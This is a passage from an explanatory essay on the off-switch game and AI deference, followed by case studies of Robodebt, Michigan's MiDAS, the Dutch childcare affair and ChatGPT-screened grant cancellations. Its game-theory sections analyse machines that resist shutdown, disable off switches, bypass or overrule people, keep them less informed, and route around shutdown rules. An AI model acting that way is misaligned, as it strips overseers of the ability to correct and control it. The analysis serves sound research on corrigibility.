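defer: E[max(U, 0)]

where E means the average over everything the machine considers possible. Since max(U, 0) is never less than U and never less than 0, deferring is never worse than either alternative. It is strictly better whenever the machine thinks U could be positive or negative.

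Suppose a housing agency's system must decide whether to move an older tenant to a flat nearer the hospital. It estimates a 60% chance that the move would be worth +10 to her and a 40% chance that it would be worth −10. Moving her without asking has an expected value of 6 − 4 = 2, and dropping the idea is worth 0. If she decides, she accepts in the good case and refuses in the bad one, so leaving the decision to her has an expected value of 6.

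Waiting for her answer helps only if the machine treats that answer as evidence about U, the move's value to her. If it expects her to say yes 70% of the time whether or not the move would suit her, waiting is worth 0.7 × 2 = 1.4, less than the 2 it expects from acting without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare a refusal unrelated to the move's value to a lightning strike, which a machine has reason to guard against.

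### When people make mistakes

Now suppose the tenant gives the wrong answer with probability e. Deferring is then worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

which falls below 2 once e exceeds 0.4. Above that error rate, the system moves her without asking. When the possible gain and loss are equal, a machine that thinks an act is probably good will ask only if the person is less likely to be wrong than it is.

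| Machine's confidence that the act is good | Value of acting | Value of asking someone who is never wrong | Error rate above which it stops asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 20% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 5% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that the machine has to estimate both its own reliability and the person's. Its estimate of the person's reliability is also a prediction about a person, so it can be as overconfident as any other.

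A system that overestimates its own accuracy can, as a result, underestimate the accuracy of the people who review its proposals. Suppose a system gives each of its proposals a 95% chance of being good when the true figure is 80%, and an official who never makes mistakes reviews them. A good proposal is worth 10 if carried out, a bad one is worth −10, and a rejected one is worth 0. The official rejects 20% of the proposals. If the system keeps its 95% estimate, it concludes that at most 5% were bad and that the official wrongly rejected at least 15%. It then calculates that acting alone is worth 9 per proposal and asking is worth at most 8, so it stops asking. In reality, acting alone is worth 6 and asking is worth 8.

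Some people really shouldn't have the final say. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. They assume that other people make more mistakes when less is at stake, and approve an act with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

where a higher β means a more error-prone person. With β at 5, someone chooses wrongly about 12% of the time when 10 units are at stake and 45% of the time when only 1 is. Such a person would be a poor judge of small matters but a decent safeguard against disasters. That may fit a tenant deciding about her own home. It fits less well for a minister approving a pension reform, where the stakes are high and the consequences are hard to foresee.

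If the machine's estimate of U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the advantage of deferring over the machine's best alternative is

σ² × R − |μ| × C

Here R is the average rate at which the person's chance of approving rises with U, and C is the chance that the person overrules the machine's best guess. Uncertainty helps only in proportion to how well the person's answers track what is good for them. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise proves that when people are imperfectly rational, a machine will leave its off switch alone only if it has some uncertainty.

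Designers can't solve the problem by making a machine as uncertain as possible. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, a machine did the most good when its uncertainty matched its evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more likely to ask but less useful, and the loss grew with the number of actions it could choose from.

### Errors the machine isn't uncertain about

A machine can be uncertain about what someone wants and still be unable to learn it from them. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a system that chooses between a safe act worth 1 and a risky one. Depending on their preferences, the risky act is worth 2 to half of people and −50 to the other half. In 10% of cases a programmer has made a sign error, so the system calculates +54 instead of −50.

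The faulty system doesn't know which preference the person has, but it values the risky act at 2 under one and 54 under the other. Both are better than 1, so nothing the person says can change its choice. In 5% of cases the system is faulty and the person has the preference that makes the risky act harmful. These cases lower the person's average outcome by 2.5, and the other 95% can raise it by at most 1.9, so the person loses on average whatever instructions they give. An off switch doesn't help if the system can ignore it, because the system treats an instruction to shut down as more evidence about the person's preference, which can't change its choice.

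Carey argues that people need an off switch most when everything else has failed, and that the fault may be in the part of the system that was supposed to make it obey. A real fault could be less obvious than a sign error. If the housing agency's model scores flats only by rent and distance to the hospital, it leaves out the neighbour who does the tenant's shopping. When the tenant refuses to move, the model can only classify her refusal as a mistake.

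*Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) found this pattern in a more general model. A robot obeyed too little when its model omitted something the person cared about, and obeyed more when its model included irrelevant factors. The paper therefore suggests giving robots more complex models, so that they err towards obedience. It also proposes a trial period in which the robot follows orders and checks whether its model predicts them. Carey replies that a system that can detect some kinds of error will still resist correction of the kinds it can't detect.

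### Whether deference ends with learning

Even with a good model, each answer leaves the machine less uncertain, so it has less reason to ask again. In the table, the advantage of asking someone who is never wrong falls from 4 when the machine is 60% sure to 0.1 when it is 99% sure. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, argues that a machine that has learned all it can has no reason left to defer. If it foresees reaching that point, it may resist being switched off now so that it can finish learning and then act.

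Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an AI that thinks people want either blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and a programmer reaches for the off switch. The AI now knows that blue paperclips were wrong, but not which of the other two is right. Shutting down might be better than guessing, since people would then pursue what they really want. But by its own measure, the AI would do better still to stay on, find out which of the two people prefer, and make that. If people want neither, learning more will make it more certain of a wrong answer.

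Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted that if a machine can learn about U, the value of its action to people, from other sources, it may disable its off switch, consult those sources and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) still lists the absence of such sources among the conditions for deference, along with calibrated uncertainty and people whose interventions are rational enough to be informative.

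In a reply published by Astral Codex Ten, Russell argues that an AI could become certain of such a bad goal only if its designers had given the true goal zero probability at the start. Given a broad enough range of possible goals, it would gradually move towards what people want, acting cautiously and asking permission along the way. If it ended up slightly wrong and people got 99.9% of the possible benefit, they would probably still be much better off than through their own efforts. Russell also points out that "keep observing" is itself an act, so the AI has a reason to ask permission for that too unless it is guaranteed to be harmless.

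Yudkowsky answers that a machine will stop investigating when it no longer expects useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. He thinks every learning rule anyone now knows how to write would leave the machine far from human values at that point. A perfect rule would produce a machine that people could safely leave in charge, but it wouldn't let them switch it off. A machine whose designers had left out a line of code wouldn't let them add it.

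According to Astral Codex Ten, the dispute depends on whether the AI could end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct. Since models of people are generally misspecified, Russell's condition is hard to meet. The remaining error would not necessarily be disastrous, but Carey's example shows that a single sign error can be.

A housing agency is nowhere near having learned everything. Each tenant has wishes that the system hasn't encountered, and those wishes change, so there is always reason to ask again. The more immediate danger is that the system, or the agency that owns it, will treat the learning as finished too early.

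### Misleading answers and unwanted information

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, shows how little human error it takes to stop a confident machine from asking. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her could be anything from −10 to 90, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40. If Alice always answers correctly, asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. If her answer is misleading with probability ε, asking is worth

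40.5 − 41ε

so Rob stops asking once ε exceeds about 1.2%. The line might be bad, or Alice might be lying or deceiving herself about what she wants.

Neth also shows that a system can listen to someone and still overrule them. Suppose ε is 2% and Alice says no. Rob now puts the chance that she doesn't want the hotel at 84%. But she would gain an average of 45 if she does want it and lose only 5 if she doesn't, so booking still has an expected value of about +2.8, and Rob books it. A governing AI could similarly hold a public consultation, take every objection into account correctly and go ahead anyway.

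Neth accepts that Rob can reasonably ignore an answer that is probably less reliable than its own judgement, provided Rob's initial probabilities are reasonable. But the off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from having to specify people's preferences correctly. If Rob's deference depends on its initial probabilities, designers have to get those right instead, which may be just as hard.

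Some machines may not seek the information at all. The standard theorem that free information never hurts applies to agents that maximise expected value and are certain they will update by Bayes' rule. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may avoid evidence because it could be misleading. Worst-case rules may therefore make a system more cautious about acting but less likely to ask for information. Exact updating is also too computationally demanding in general, so a realistic machine should expect to get some updates wrong. Neth concludes that proofs of deference rest either on strong assumptions that real machines may not meet or on weak ones that don't prove much.

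### When the machine knows things the person doesn't

In the original game, the person knows everything relevant. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when the machine has private information. In the paper's example, someone wants an AI to run code that deletes files. The person knows whether their operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, while the AI knows whether the code is of an old or new type. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

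| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the person does best by approving on version 2.0 and refusing on version 1.0, for an average of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the AI runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. So an AI that is working perfectly for a perfectly rational person should bypass that person half the time.

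Garber and colleagues prove that a machine that has all the person's information never needs to ask, while a machine that has no information the person lacks can always defer. An official who reads the same file as the AI has no new facts to offer, so the first result applies. The proof assumes the AI reasons flawlessly, but the official might still catch a mistake in its reasoning. The tenant does have new facts, so the agency would learn more by asking her than by having an official approve the system's recommendation.

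Measures that ought to encourage deference, such as giving the person more information, can reduce it. In another version of the file game, the AI asks about both types of code when the person knows only the first digit of the version number, but about only one type when the person knows the whole number.

Communication can have the same effect. Garber and colleagues describe an AI that can observe three situations, two of them rare. If it can't send the person any information, its best policy is always to defer. If it can send one of two messages, it can use them to tell the person which of the rare situations has occurred, and handle the common one alone. If each rare situation has a 1% chance, it then defers only 2% of the time. With three messages it can tell the person everything and always defer again. (With the paper's exact payoffs, a policy that always defers does equally well in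 the two-message case, but a small change to the payoffs breaks the tie.)

In these examples, the person gets a higher payoff when the AI defers less. Garber and colleagues warn that the payoff may not include everything people care about. The examples also assume that the person understands what they can infer from the AI's decision to ask them. Someone who ignores that information can end up worse off when they know more, which could give the AI a reason to keep them less informed.

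### Predicting an answer instead of asking

In the off-switch game, the AI is uncertain about what a person wants. A governing AI mostly forecasts what people will do, which can be a poor guide to what they want. Suppose that 95% of tenants will obey an order to move without appealing, and that tenants who would be harmed by the move are no more likely to appeal than the rest, perhaps because they don't know how. The agency's 95% forecast can be perfectly calibrated and still give no information about who wants to move. With the earlier payoffs, allowing appeals is worth 0.95 × 2 = 1.9, so the system would do slightly better by its own measure if it made the orders final.

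The system has a reason to consult tenants only if it is uncertain about what they want and expects their answers to be informative. Making it less certain about whether they will comply wouldn't give it that reason.

Even then, it could take a shortcut by predicting what the tenant would say and acting on the prediction. Suppose she always knows what is best for her, and the system predicts her answer correctly 90% of the time, whether that answer is yes or no. Acting on the prediction is worth

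0.6 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.1 × 10 = 5

compared with 6 for asking. The system will therefore skip the question whenever asking costs more than 1 in delay or staff time.

A real answer can contain facts that the agency doesn't have, but the system computes a predicted answer from data it already holds. If X is those data, the most that any decision based on predicted answers can be worth is

E[max(E[U | X], 0)]

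If a system decides from its data alone whether to act, the expected value is at most max(E[U], 0), where U is the value of the act and not acting is worth 0. This is never more than E[max(U, 0)], the value of asking someone who is always right. The two are equal only if the data already settle whether the act would be good. A tenant whose sister moved in next door last week can mention it, but a prediction from last month's file can't take it into account.

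*Human Control* (2023) studies an idea close to this shortcut. The paper calls an agent "shutdown aligned" if it shuts down whenever a vigilant person would have asked it to. It proves that an agent trying to learn and serve a person's preferences has this property under several conditions. One is that the agent knows everything the person has observed, and no housing agency knows everything its tenants have observed.

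Current models are also well short of 90% accuracy. Judging by Peng and colleagues' tests of digital twins, an agency that consulted a tenant's twin would mostly get the answers of a generic tenant. Unless the agency kept asking a random sample of real tenants, it would have no new answers to check the twins against.

### Deference as a fixed rule

Designers and legislators can require a system to defer to people whatever it estimates. In Carey's game, this requirement turns the person's average loss into an average gain of 0.9. The person orders the safe act and then tells the system to shut down if it does anything else. In 90% of cases the system works and obeys, and the person gains 1. In the rest it is faulty and starts on the risky act, but it has to stop when told, so the person gains 0. The requirement depends on one small piece of code working, while deference based on uncertainty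 depends on the whole model of people's preferences being sound.

A system may still find a way around the rule. When Carey adds a route that avoids the point where the shutdown command works, the faulty system takes that route. Designers could reward the system for shutting down, but if the reward is large, even a working system will shut itself down. If they set the reward equal to what the system would expect to gain by continuing, it will still avoid the off switch if avoiding it brings even a slight benefit.

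*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) considers making shutdown the AI's main goal. Such an AI wouldn't resist being turned off, but designers would have to stop it from destroying the world to get itself shut down, or from first creating other powerful systems to make sure it stays off. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes an alternative by Nayebi that puts goals in strict order, so no gain on a lower goal can make up for a loss on a higher one. Nayebi proves that this design meets standard criteria for accepting correction without requiring the AI to be uncertain about what people want.

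A fixed rule that makes the system ask gives worse results when the system would make the better decision. Suppose the tenant errs 45% of the time and the system's 60% estimate is right. Asking is worth 1.5 and acting is worth 2, so the rule loses 0.5 per case. But if the true chance that the move is good is only 30%, asking is worth −1.5 and acting is worth −4, so the rule saves 2.5. The rule is therefore worthwhile if the chance that the system is this overconfident is more than one in six. All three models in Kaddour's software tests overestimated their success by even more than this. An overconfident system is also a poor judge of whether it needs such a rule, which is a reason for somebody else to decide.

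Unlike a rule in the code, a legal limit such as New Zealand's on automated benefit decisions binds the agency, which still has to build the limit into its software. The Australian agency that cancelled job seekers' payments never built the legal limits it was under into its software.

Sending every decision to a person may also be impractical. The fraud tool in the earlier example produced 6,500 flags, more than a small team could investigate properly. *The Oversight Game* addresses when to use limited human attention. An agency could require a person's decision for every act that is hard to reverse and let the system choose which of the remaining cases to send. Suppose reviewers are wrong 10% of the time, and an act gains 10 points if it is right and loses 10 if it is wrong. Asking a reviewer then gains 3 points when the system is 60% sure but only 0.5 when it is 85% sure, so the less certain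 cases should go first. An overconfident system would send too few cases, and the agency could detect this by having people review a random sample of those the system kept.

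## What happened when public agencies acted on a computer's inference

Public agencies have sometimes treated a computer's inference as a fact. Official inquiries, audits and court judgments document four cases especially well: Australia's Robodebt scheme, Michigan's unemployment fraud system, the Dutch childcare benefits affair, and the cancellation of more than 1,400 American humanities grants.

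The four systems guessed at existing facts, such as what a person had earned or whether a claimant had lied, rather than forecasting what anybody would do. This should have been easier than forecasting, because an agency could remove much of the uncertainty by checking. A payslip shows what someone earned last March, whereas nobody can check today whether a child will be in foster care in two years. Only the humanities case involved a language model, so the four cases are better evidence of how institutions handle a computer's output than of what current AI can do.

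### Robodebt

Australia's welfare agency, Centrelink, ran the scheme popularly known as Robodebt at full scale from 2016 to 2019 to recover overpaid benefits. A claimant's benefit depended on their income each fortnight, but the Tax Office's records generally gave only a total for the year. Centrelink's software spread that total evenly over the period the employer had reported, often all 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had declared.

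Suppose a woman earns 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and claims benefits for the other half. She correctly declares no income for those 13 fortnights. The software averages her annual income of 26,000 dollars over all 26 fortnights, so it calculates that she earned 1,000 dollars in each one and concealed 13,000 dollars while she was on benefits. The average is accurate for the year as a whole, but it doesn't show when she earned the money. It matches a person's income in each fortnight only if that income is steady, and people who move on and off benefits often have irregular incomes.

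Centrelink asked people to explain the difference, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. If they couldn't, it used the average to calculate a debt. Officials had previously done more of the checking themselves, for example by asking employers for records. The scheme removed the checks that could have resolved the uncertainty and left claimants to resolve it themselves.

In approving a settlement in 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least $1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them. The royal commission that investigated the scheme heard from the mothers of two young men who killed themselves after Centrelink pursued them for debts.

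The royal commission's 2023 report describes internal legal advice from 2014, before the scheme started, that the law didn't allow debts based on averages. In 2017 a member of the appeals tribunal, Terry Carney, ruled several times that an average didn't prove a debt. Centrelink didn't appeal or change its method. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, so other claimants couldn't easily learn of them.

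The scheme ended after Deanna Amato, a claimant with legal aid, took her case to the Federal Court. In November 2019 the government conceded that the decision-maker's information could not have shown that she owed the debt. Of the four cases, this one comes closest to a legal finding that an agency was more certain than its evidence allowed.

### Michigan's unemployment fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. The software looked for discrepancies between claimants' statements and employers' records. In some cases it spread a worker's wages for a quarter evenly over the weeks, the same mistake as in Robodebt.

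A discrepancy can come from a lie, an honest mistake, or an error by the employer. MiDAS sent claimants a short multiple-choice questionnaire meant to tell these apart. It asked, among other things, whether they had intentionally given false information. The questionnaire often went to online accounts that people had stopped using when their benefits ended. If a claimant didn't reply within about ten days, the software issued a finding of fraud against them.

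So the software treated silence as evidence of dishonesty. But if honest and dishonest people are equally likely to miss a message, silence doesn't change the odds of fraud. People had to prove their innocence, often without knowing what they were accused of. The penalty was four times the overpayment, plus interest, and the state could collect it from wages and tax refunds.

In 2017 the agency finished reviewing 62,784 fraud findings from the system's first 22 months.

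| How the agency had made the finding | Findings | Share it reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |
| Total | 62,784 | 70% |

An earlier review of 22,427 automated findings found an error rate of 93%, which many accounts quote for the whole system. The rate was lower where employees took part. They may have caught some errors, or they may have handled different kinds of cases. They still got more than four in ten wrong, so human involvement was a weak safeguard.

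Claimants sued in federal court in 2015, and the agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings a few months later. Michigan's supreme court ruled in 2022 that claimants could seek damages from the state, which then agreed to pay $20 million.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority pays benefits that cover part of the cost of childcare. From 2013 it used a statistical model, trained on past applications, to score new ones for the risk that they were incorrect. Officials reviewed those with the highest scores. This model came closest to the forecasters discussed so far because it had a measure of uncertainty, but it still estimated a present fact, whether an application was incorrect.

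According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), officials didn't know why the model had given an application a high score, so they couldn't tell whether the reason was a large claim, a missing form or something irrelevant. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the model had used whether an applicant was a Dutch citizen as an indicator of risk, and ruled this discriminatory.

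The tax authority then required parents to prove they were entitled to the money. If they couldn't account for part of the cost, it often reclaimed the whole year's benefit. For example, a family that had received 10,000 euros and couldn't prove it had paid its own share of 200 euros might have to repay all 10,000. Officials also decided that many parents had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, and those parents generally couldn't get an affordable repayment plan. As a result, a family could be treated the same way over a moderate suspicion about one document as over a proven large fraud.

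A better model would have solved only part of this. Many parents got into trouble without any score from the model, because investigators suspected everyone who used a particular childcare agency. Even when an error was correctly identified, the authority demanded far more money than the error involved, because it applied an all-or-nothing rule that the country's highest administrative court upheld until October 2019.

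By 2025 the Dutch state had recognised roughly 40,000 parents as victims, more than the 30,000 in Wang and colleagues' account. Journalists, a few members of parliament and the parents' lawyers spent years making the facts public before a parliamentary committee published its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), in December 2020. The government resigned a month later.

### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

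In early 2025, two employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), President Trump's cost-cutting body, arrived at the National Endowment for the Humanities, which funds research, museums and films. Trump had ordered agencies to stop funding "diversity, equity and inclusion" (DEI). *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) reports that the two employees gave ChatGPT descriptions of hundreds of grants and asked of each, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?"

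ChatGPT flagged as DEI a whaling museum that wanted to create an "inclusive" experience for visitors. It also flagged a study of how the plastics industry had influenced local policy, giving only "#DEI" as its analysis. It flagged a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an 1873 attack on Black citizens in Louisiana, because the event had affected Black civil rights.

The wording of the question removed most of the uncertainty. A project can be closely or distantly related to a subject, and a spreadsheet in the court documents published by ACLS (2026), one of the plaintiffs, graded grants' DEI involvement as high, medium, low or not applicable. The words "at all" in the question put the cut-off close to zero, so even a perfectly calibrated model could have answered yes for the whaling museum because of a faint connection. Nobody can give an error rate for the screening without an agreed definition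 of DEI, though the judge thought that many of the cancelled grants had nothing to do with DEI.

According to Ascher, DOGE adopted ChatGPT's answers and reasons wholesale. In April 2025 the endowment's acting chairman sent letters cancelling more than 1,400 grants, worth over 100 million dollars. The agency had not reviewed the projects individually, so the recipients had to go to court to show that it had no lawful reason to stop paying them.

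On 7 May 2026, Judge Colleen McMahon ruled for the recipients on grounds unrelated to calibration and permanently barred the government from giving the cancellations any effect. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing viewpoints, and had denied equal protection by singling out projects about particular races or sexes. She also found that DOGE had no authority to end the grants, according to WTOP News' *Judge rules Trump administration’s cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional* (2026). She also held that targeting grants awarded under President Biden violated the First Amendment because it discriminated by perceived political association, as the Free Speech Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* explains.

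The government had argued that any discrimination was ChatGPT's doing. McMahon compared this to the comedian Flip Wilson's character Geraldine, who said the devil made her do it. DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers, so the classifications were the government's own. Other courts don't have to follow this reasoning, but if they did, an agency that acted on a machine's output couldn't blame the machine for discrimination.

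A more accurate classifier wouldn't have made the cancellations lawful, because it would only have found the disfavoured projects more reliably. The government also ran into this problem without AI. In a related case, lawyers for the University of California said that agencies had found grants to cancel by searching applications for words such as "diversity" and "climate change". An appeals court held that those cancellations probably violated the First Amendment too, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the government's appeal, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court rejects case on Trump's bid to cut research grants*.

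The government appealed McMahon's ruling on 6 July 2026 but must comply with it in the meantime, according to ACLS. The endowment has begun to restore the grants. The ruling offers little help to a claimant wrongly accused by software that ignored race, sex and opinion, who would need a different legal argument.

### Whether people use a machine's stated doubt

Robodebt and MiDAS gave officials no usable probability, and ChatGPT was asked only for a classification. One remedy is to show officials the estimated probability that an inference is correct and let them decide, but this works only if they respond sensibly to that number.

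*Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust, Reliance, and Decision Efficacy* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested this in two experiments. In the first, people made decisions with advice from an AI whose stated confidence was too high, too low or about right. They relied too much on the overconfident AI and too little on the underconfident one, and made worse decisions with either than with the calibrated one. Most had difficulty noticing that the confidence levels were wrong.

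In the second experiment, the researchers told people how well calibrated the AI was. This helped them recognise the bad calibration, but their decisions didn't improve, because they trusted the AI too little and rejected good advice. Warning users that a tool is overconfident is therefore a poor substitute for recalibrating it. A user who learns that a stated 90% is too high still doesn't know whether it should be 80% or 40%.

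However, calibrated confidence isn't always the most useful to show. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) used data from thousands of interactions to model how people take advice from an AI, then adjusted the confidence it displayed to get the best final judgements from users. In tests with hundreds of people on four tasks, users often did better when the AI appeared more confident than it was.

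This happens because people tend to give advice too little weight. Suppose an official starts at 50%, sees a correct forecast of 70%, and moves only halfway towards it, to 60%. If the screen shows 90% instead, the same official ends up at 70%, which is right. But this depends on the official continuing to discount the number. A new colleague who takes the 90% at face value will be badly overconfident, and software that automatically stops payments above 80% will stop them when the correct forecast is only 70%. An exaggerated figure would also be hard to defend to the person it describes. An agency with power over people has good reason to record the correct probability, even if showing an exaggerated one gets better results in an experiment.

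A different problem arises when the official has information that the tool lacks. In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023), Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that calibrated confidence can mislead even a rational user in this case. Suppose a fraud tool gives one set of files a 60% chance of fraud and another set 80%, and both figures are right on average. An official phones all the claimants and finds half of each set evasive. In the 60% set, 95% of the evasive claimants have committed fraud and 25% of the others have. In the 80% set, evasiveness is only a sign of nerves, so the rate is 80% whether or not a claimant is evasive.

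Among evasive claimants, those with the lower score are more likely to be guilty (95% against 80%). An official who follows the common-sense rule of trusting higher scores more will rank the two groups in the wrong order. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez show that multicalibration solves this problem if the groups are defined by how confident the official is. The tool would then need separate figures for claimants the official found suspicious and those the official did not, so officials would have to record their impressions before seeing the score.

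Evidence from child-protection work is more encouraging about human judgement. A technical fault caused the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to show call screeners some incorrect scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared these with the scores the tool should have shown. Screeners were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They could do this because they had other information, including what the caller had told them and the family's records. When Michigan's software acted alone, claimants had no human reviewer who could catch its errors.

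Officials don't necessarily defer to computers more than to people. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) describes three Dutch experiments in which participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. In the second experiment, with 904 people, participants followed advice more readily when it matched stereotypes about an ethnic group, whatever its source. The 1,345 civil servants in the third experiment didn't show this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the childcare affair, then in the news, had made them more alert to discrimination.

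These studies suggest that people can use a machine's uncertainty estimate when it is well calibrated and they have independent information and time to think, but that they can't correct a badly calibrated estimate just by looking at it. None of the studies involved an official with thousands of flags to clear and a savings target to meet, conditions closer to those under which Robodebt operated.

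### What administrative law asks of an agency

American law already limits how far an agency may rely on a confident answer. The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions, requires courts to set aside decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". A decision is arbitrary if, for example, the agency ignored an important aspect of the problem or gave an explanation that contradicts its own evidence.

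In his essay for The Regulatory Review, Coglianese asks whether the head of the Environmental Protection Agency could tighten the ozone limit solely on ChatGPT's recommendation. ChatGPT readily produces a recommendation to lower the limit from 70 to 60 parts per billion, with plausible reasons. But Coglianese concludes that the agency would lose in court if it relied only on that output. It would need a record showing that it had studied the health evidence and compared several limits, including the current one. A language model's answer reflects patterns in text rather than a comparison of what each limit would do.

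DOGE staff used a language model to identify contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs that were not "directly supporting patient care", and treated the results as candidates for cancellation. The model apparently flagged contracts for critical safety equipment. It processed the contracts' text but could not assess whether a hospital could do the work itself. The employee who wrote the code later said, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says."

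Coglianese argues that an agency may lawfully use an automated tool, even for important tasks, once it has shown that the tool does the job properly and serves a justified purpose. This is most feasible for narrow tools that do a repetitive task. If a tool has proved better than people, he thinks that deliberately refusing to use it would almost certainly be arbitrary too. An agency therefore has a legal reason to find out whether the tool or people are more accurate, but the comparison has to cover the whole task. For example, evidence that a tool reads contracts faster than an employee doesn't show that it can identify which ones a hospital needs.

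Older cases about mathematical models impose more specific duties. An agency that relies on a model has to explain its assumptions and methods, defend any part that someone challenges, and stay aware of the model's limits. In *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, Ascher and Lewis infer that an agency using a language model to write regulations must explain how it chose and prompted the model, how it checked the answers, and why it considers them reliable. Michigan's agency could hardly have explained why it considered its fraud findings reliable, since its own review later reversed most of them.

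Ascher and Lewis also argue that officials must do some of the thinking themselves. A DOGE plan to abolish half of all federal regulations allowed 12 minutes for a person to review each AI-generated proposal and 0.01 seconds for each public comment, or 100 seconds for 10,000 comments. The law requires agencies to consider significant comments, and one court has warned that relying on badly skewed staff summaries may violate that duty. A language model's summaries could be skewed in the same way.

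Officials must also keep an open mind. Courts can disqualify an official whose mind is unalterably closed on a critical matter, although Ascher and Lewis know of no case in which anyone has met this standard. They think an AI might meet it, because a prompt could make a model incapable of conceding that an objection has merit, whereas even an opinionated official can be persuaded. Such a model would resemble one that gives a hypothesis zero probability, which no evidence can then raise.

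Ascher and Lewis call their analysis provisional and accept that pure rubber-stamping may be unrealistic. DOGE's former general counsel has said that agencies will still need people to do substantial work. Ascher and Lewis's argument also concerns general regulations, but when an agency takes something from an individual, the Constitution usually requires notice and a chance to be heard. A federal appeals court relied on those rights in 2019 when it allowed a suit by Michigan claimants to proceed.

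After the humanities ruling, Ascher proposed that an agency should use a language model only where accountable officials can meaningfully check its work. A model could summarise research or look for weaknesses in a draft, since an expert can read the same material, but it would be unsuitable where nobody could in practice tell whether its answer was right. This test would exclude many forecasts about individuals if officials had to check each one, but an agency could still check a forecasting tool's overall record.

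None of these duties requires an agency to publish a calibration curve. A court reviewing a decision under them asks whether the explanation is reasonable, not whether outcomes the tool rated 70% likely happened about 70% of the time. The duties still give agencies a reason to test their tools, because an agency can defend its reliance on a tool much more easily with results from a proper test.

### Appeals, audits and reasons as error correction

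An appeal corrects one decision, but it improves the system only if the agency learns from the result. In Robodebt, every debt based on averages had the same flaw, so the tribunal's rulings in 2017 were evidence about hundreds of thousands of cases. Centrelink accepted each ruling in the individual case and kept using the method on everyone else for more than two years. If agencies had to either appeal such a ruling or apply it to all similar cases, Centrelink would have had to defend the method or stop using it much sooner.

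Appeals are also a bad measure of accuracy, because most people who could win don't appeal. If 5% of the 4,900 honest claimants in the earlier fraud example appealed and won, the agency would see 245 reversals among its 6,500 flags. Judged by those reversals, its tool would look 96% accurate, though only about 25% of the flags were right. People who never received a notice are especially unlikely to appeal, so failing to notify people can make a system look more accurate.

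An appeal body can make the same mistake as the agency. Dutch parents went to court, but for years the judges upheld the all-or-nothing rule, and each failed appeal must have made the authority more confident. The highest court changed its position in 2019, though the parents' evidence was the same as before.

An audit doesn't depend on who complains, because the auditor picks the cases. When a system is often wrong, a small audit is enough to show it. If 85% of Michigan's automated findings were wrong, a random sample of 50 would have contained about 42 errors, give or take five. The agency could have run this check in the first few months, before it had made tens of thousands of accusations. An auditor would need a larger sample to detect smaller problems, such as several hundred cases to tell a 5% error rate from a 10% one.

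The auditor has to establish the truth independently of the software. An auditor who only checked that the software followed its rules would have passed Robodebt, which applied its formula correctly. For facts such as past earnings, the auditor can ask the employer. Forecasts are harder to audit because their outcomes may not be known for years, and nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released.

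A duty to give reasons takes effect before an appeal or an audit, and it gives people a chance to supply a fact the agency is missing. Many Robodebt claimants could have spotted the mistake at once if their letters had said "we divided your yearly income by 26." Michigan's claimants often didn't know what they had supposedly lied about, and Dutch officials didn't know why an application had a high score.

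Language models weaken this safeguard because they can write a fluent justification for almost any decision in seconds. Someone who receives a well-written letter can't tell whether the reasons in it influenced the decision. In the humanities case, the reasons helped the plaintiffs mainly because they were blunt. ChatGPT had written that a book "explores a Black-led project", and Ascher notes that such direct evidence of discrimination is extremely rare in constitutional cases. An agency would be harder to catch if all it learned from the case was to ask the model for more tactful reasons.

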